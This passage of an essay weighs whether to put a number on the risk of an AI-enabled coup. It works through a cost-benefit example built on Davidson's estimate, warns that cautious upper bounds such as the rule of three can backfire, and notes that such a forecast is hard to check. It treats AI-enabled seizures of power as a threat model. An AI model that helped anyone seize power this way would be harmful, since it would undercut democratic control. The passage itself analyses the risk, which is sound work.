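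The best argument for estimating a probability is that people who decide how much to spend on prevention already rely on one, even if they never state it. Suppose a coup would do 10,000 units of harm and a safeguard would halve the risk. If the safeguard costs one unit a year, it is worth having when the yearly risk is above 0.02 per cent. Davidson's estimate is well above that, so even someone who thinks it is ten times too high should accept the safeguard. If the safeguard costs 100 units a year, the risk has to be above 2 per cent, and Davidson's estimate is lower than that.

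This also shows the danger of using the rule of three as a cautious estimate. With its risk of 7.5 per cent, the safeguard would seem worth 375 units a year, compared with about 18 on Davidson's figure. Winkler and colleagues warn that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in such calculations. A government that relied on one might adopt drastic measures, such as limiting the best models to a handful of officials, which could make a self-coup easier.

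The argument against giving a probability is that nobody will be able to check it for a long time. Forecasters can check their predictions of ordinary coups against several attempts a year. Davidson's estimate covers one country for 30 years. The chance of no coup in that period is 90 per cent on his view and 98 per cent if AI adds nothing to the risk, so 30 years without a coup would be only weak evidence against his estimate.
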